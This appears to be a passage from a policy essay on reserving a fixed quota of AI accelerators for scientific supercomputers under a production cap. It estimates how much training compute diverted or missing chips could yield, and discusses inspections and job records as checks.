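Suppose a product cap halves production from 9 million H100-equivalents a year to 4.5 million, and regulators reserve 2 per cent, or 90,000, for science. Large supercomputers would need about 73,000 of these. The other 17,000 could go to shared university machines, enough to build three the size of Isambard-AI every year.

A more generous government might try to preserve the public sector's share of AI supercomputers, which had fallen below 20 per cent by 2025, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). But 20 per cent of the quota would be 900,000 H100-equivalents a year, twelve times what the large machines need, and much of it would probably be used for AI training labelled as science.

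The table shows how the smaller reserve would fare under different kinds of misuse. The figures are somewhat pessimistic because they assume that the chips achieve 40 per cent of their rated speed and work together without delays.

| Misuse | H100-equivalents | Time to 10²⁴ operations | Time to 5 × 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| One group diverts a whole year's reserve | 90,000 | 8 hours | 5 months |
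| A laboratory misuses a machine like El Capitan | 45,000 | 16 hours | 11 months |
| 5 per cent goes missing every year for five years | 22,500 | 31 hours | 21 months |
| 5 per cent goes missing in one year | 4,500 | 6.5 days | 9 years |

Missing chips are the easier problem. Aarne and Petrie suggest random visits to confirm that registered owners still have their chips. Inspectors who checked 900 of the 90,000 each year would almost certainly notice if 4,500 were missing, and would have a 59 per cent chance of noticing if 90 were. Even if 4,500 disappeared unnoticed every year for five years, the loss would be a tenth of the number of existing chips that governments might never find. Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten's introduction to Plan A that the two countries expect to trace 98.5 per cent of existing chips. The other 1.5 per cent of today's 15 million H100-equivalents would be 225,000.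 Plan A estimates that a secret project with that share would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

Misuse inside a registered laboratory is harder to prevent, because the chips would never leave their approved location. Regulators could require records of the jobs run on any machine built with reserve chips, and count machines meant for AI training against the ordinary quota instead. Otherwise, one such machine, Solstice, would use up two and a half years of the reserve. Weapons laboratories that refused to share records could keep their existing machines or buy chips that are slow at low-precision arithmetic, if any manufacturer made them.

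The reserve should also be a fixed quantity rather than a percentage. If governments tightened the cap to 900,000 H100-equivalents a year, 2 per cent would be 18,000, a quarter of what large supercomputers need. If they loosened it, a percentage would give laboratories chips they had no scientific use for. Under a cap that still allowed companies millions of accelerators, reserving 90,000 for science would add little danger. Under the MIRI draft, even the smallest loss in the table could provide enough chips to break the training ban within a week, so inspectors would have to monitor what the machines were running as well as count the chips.
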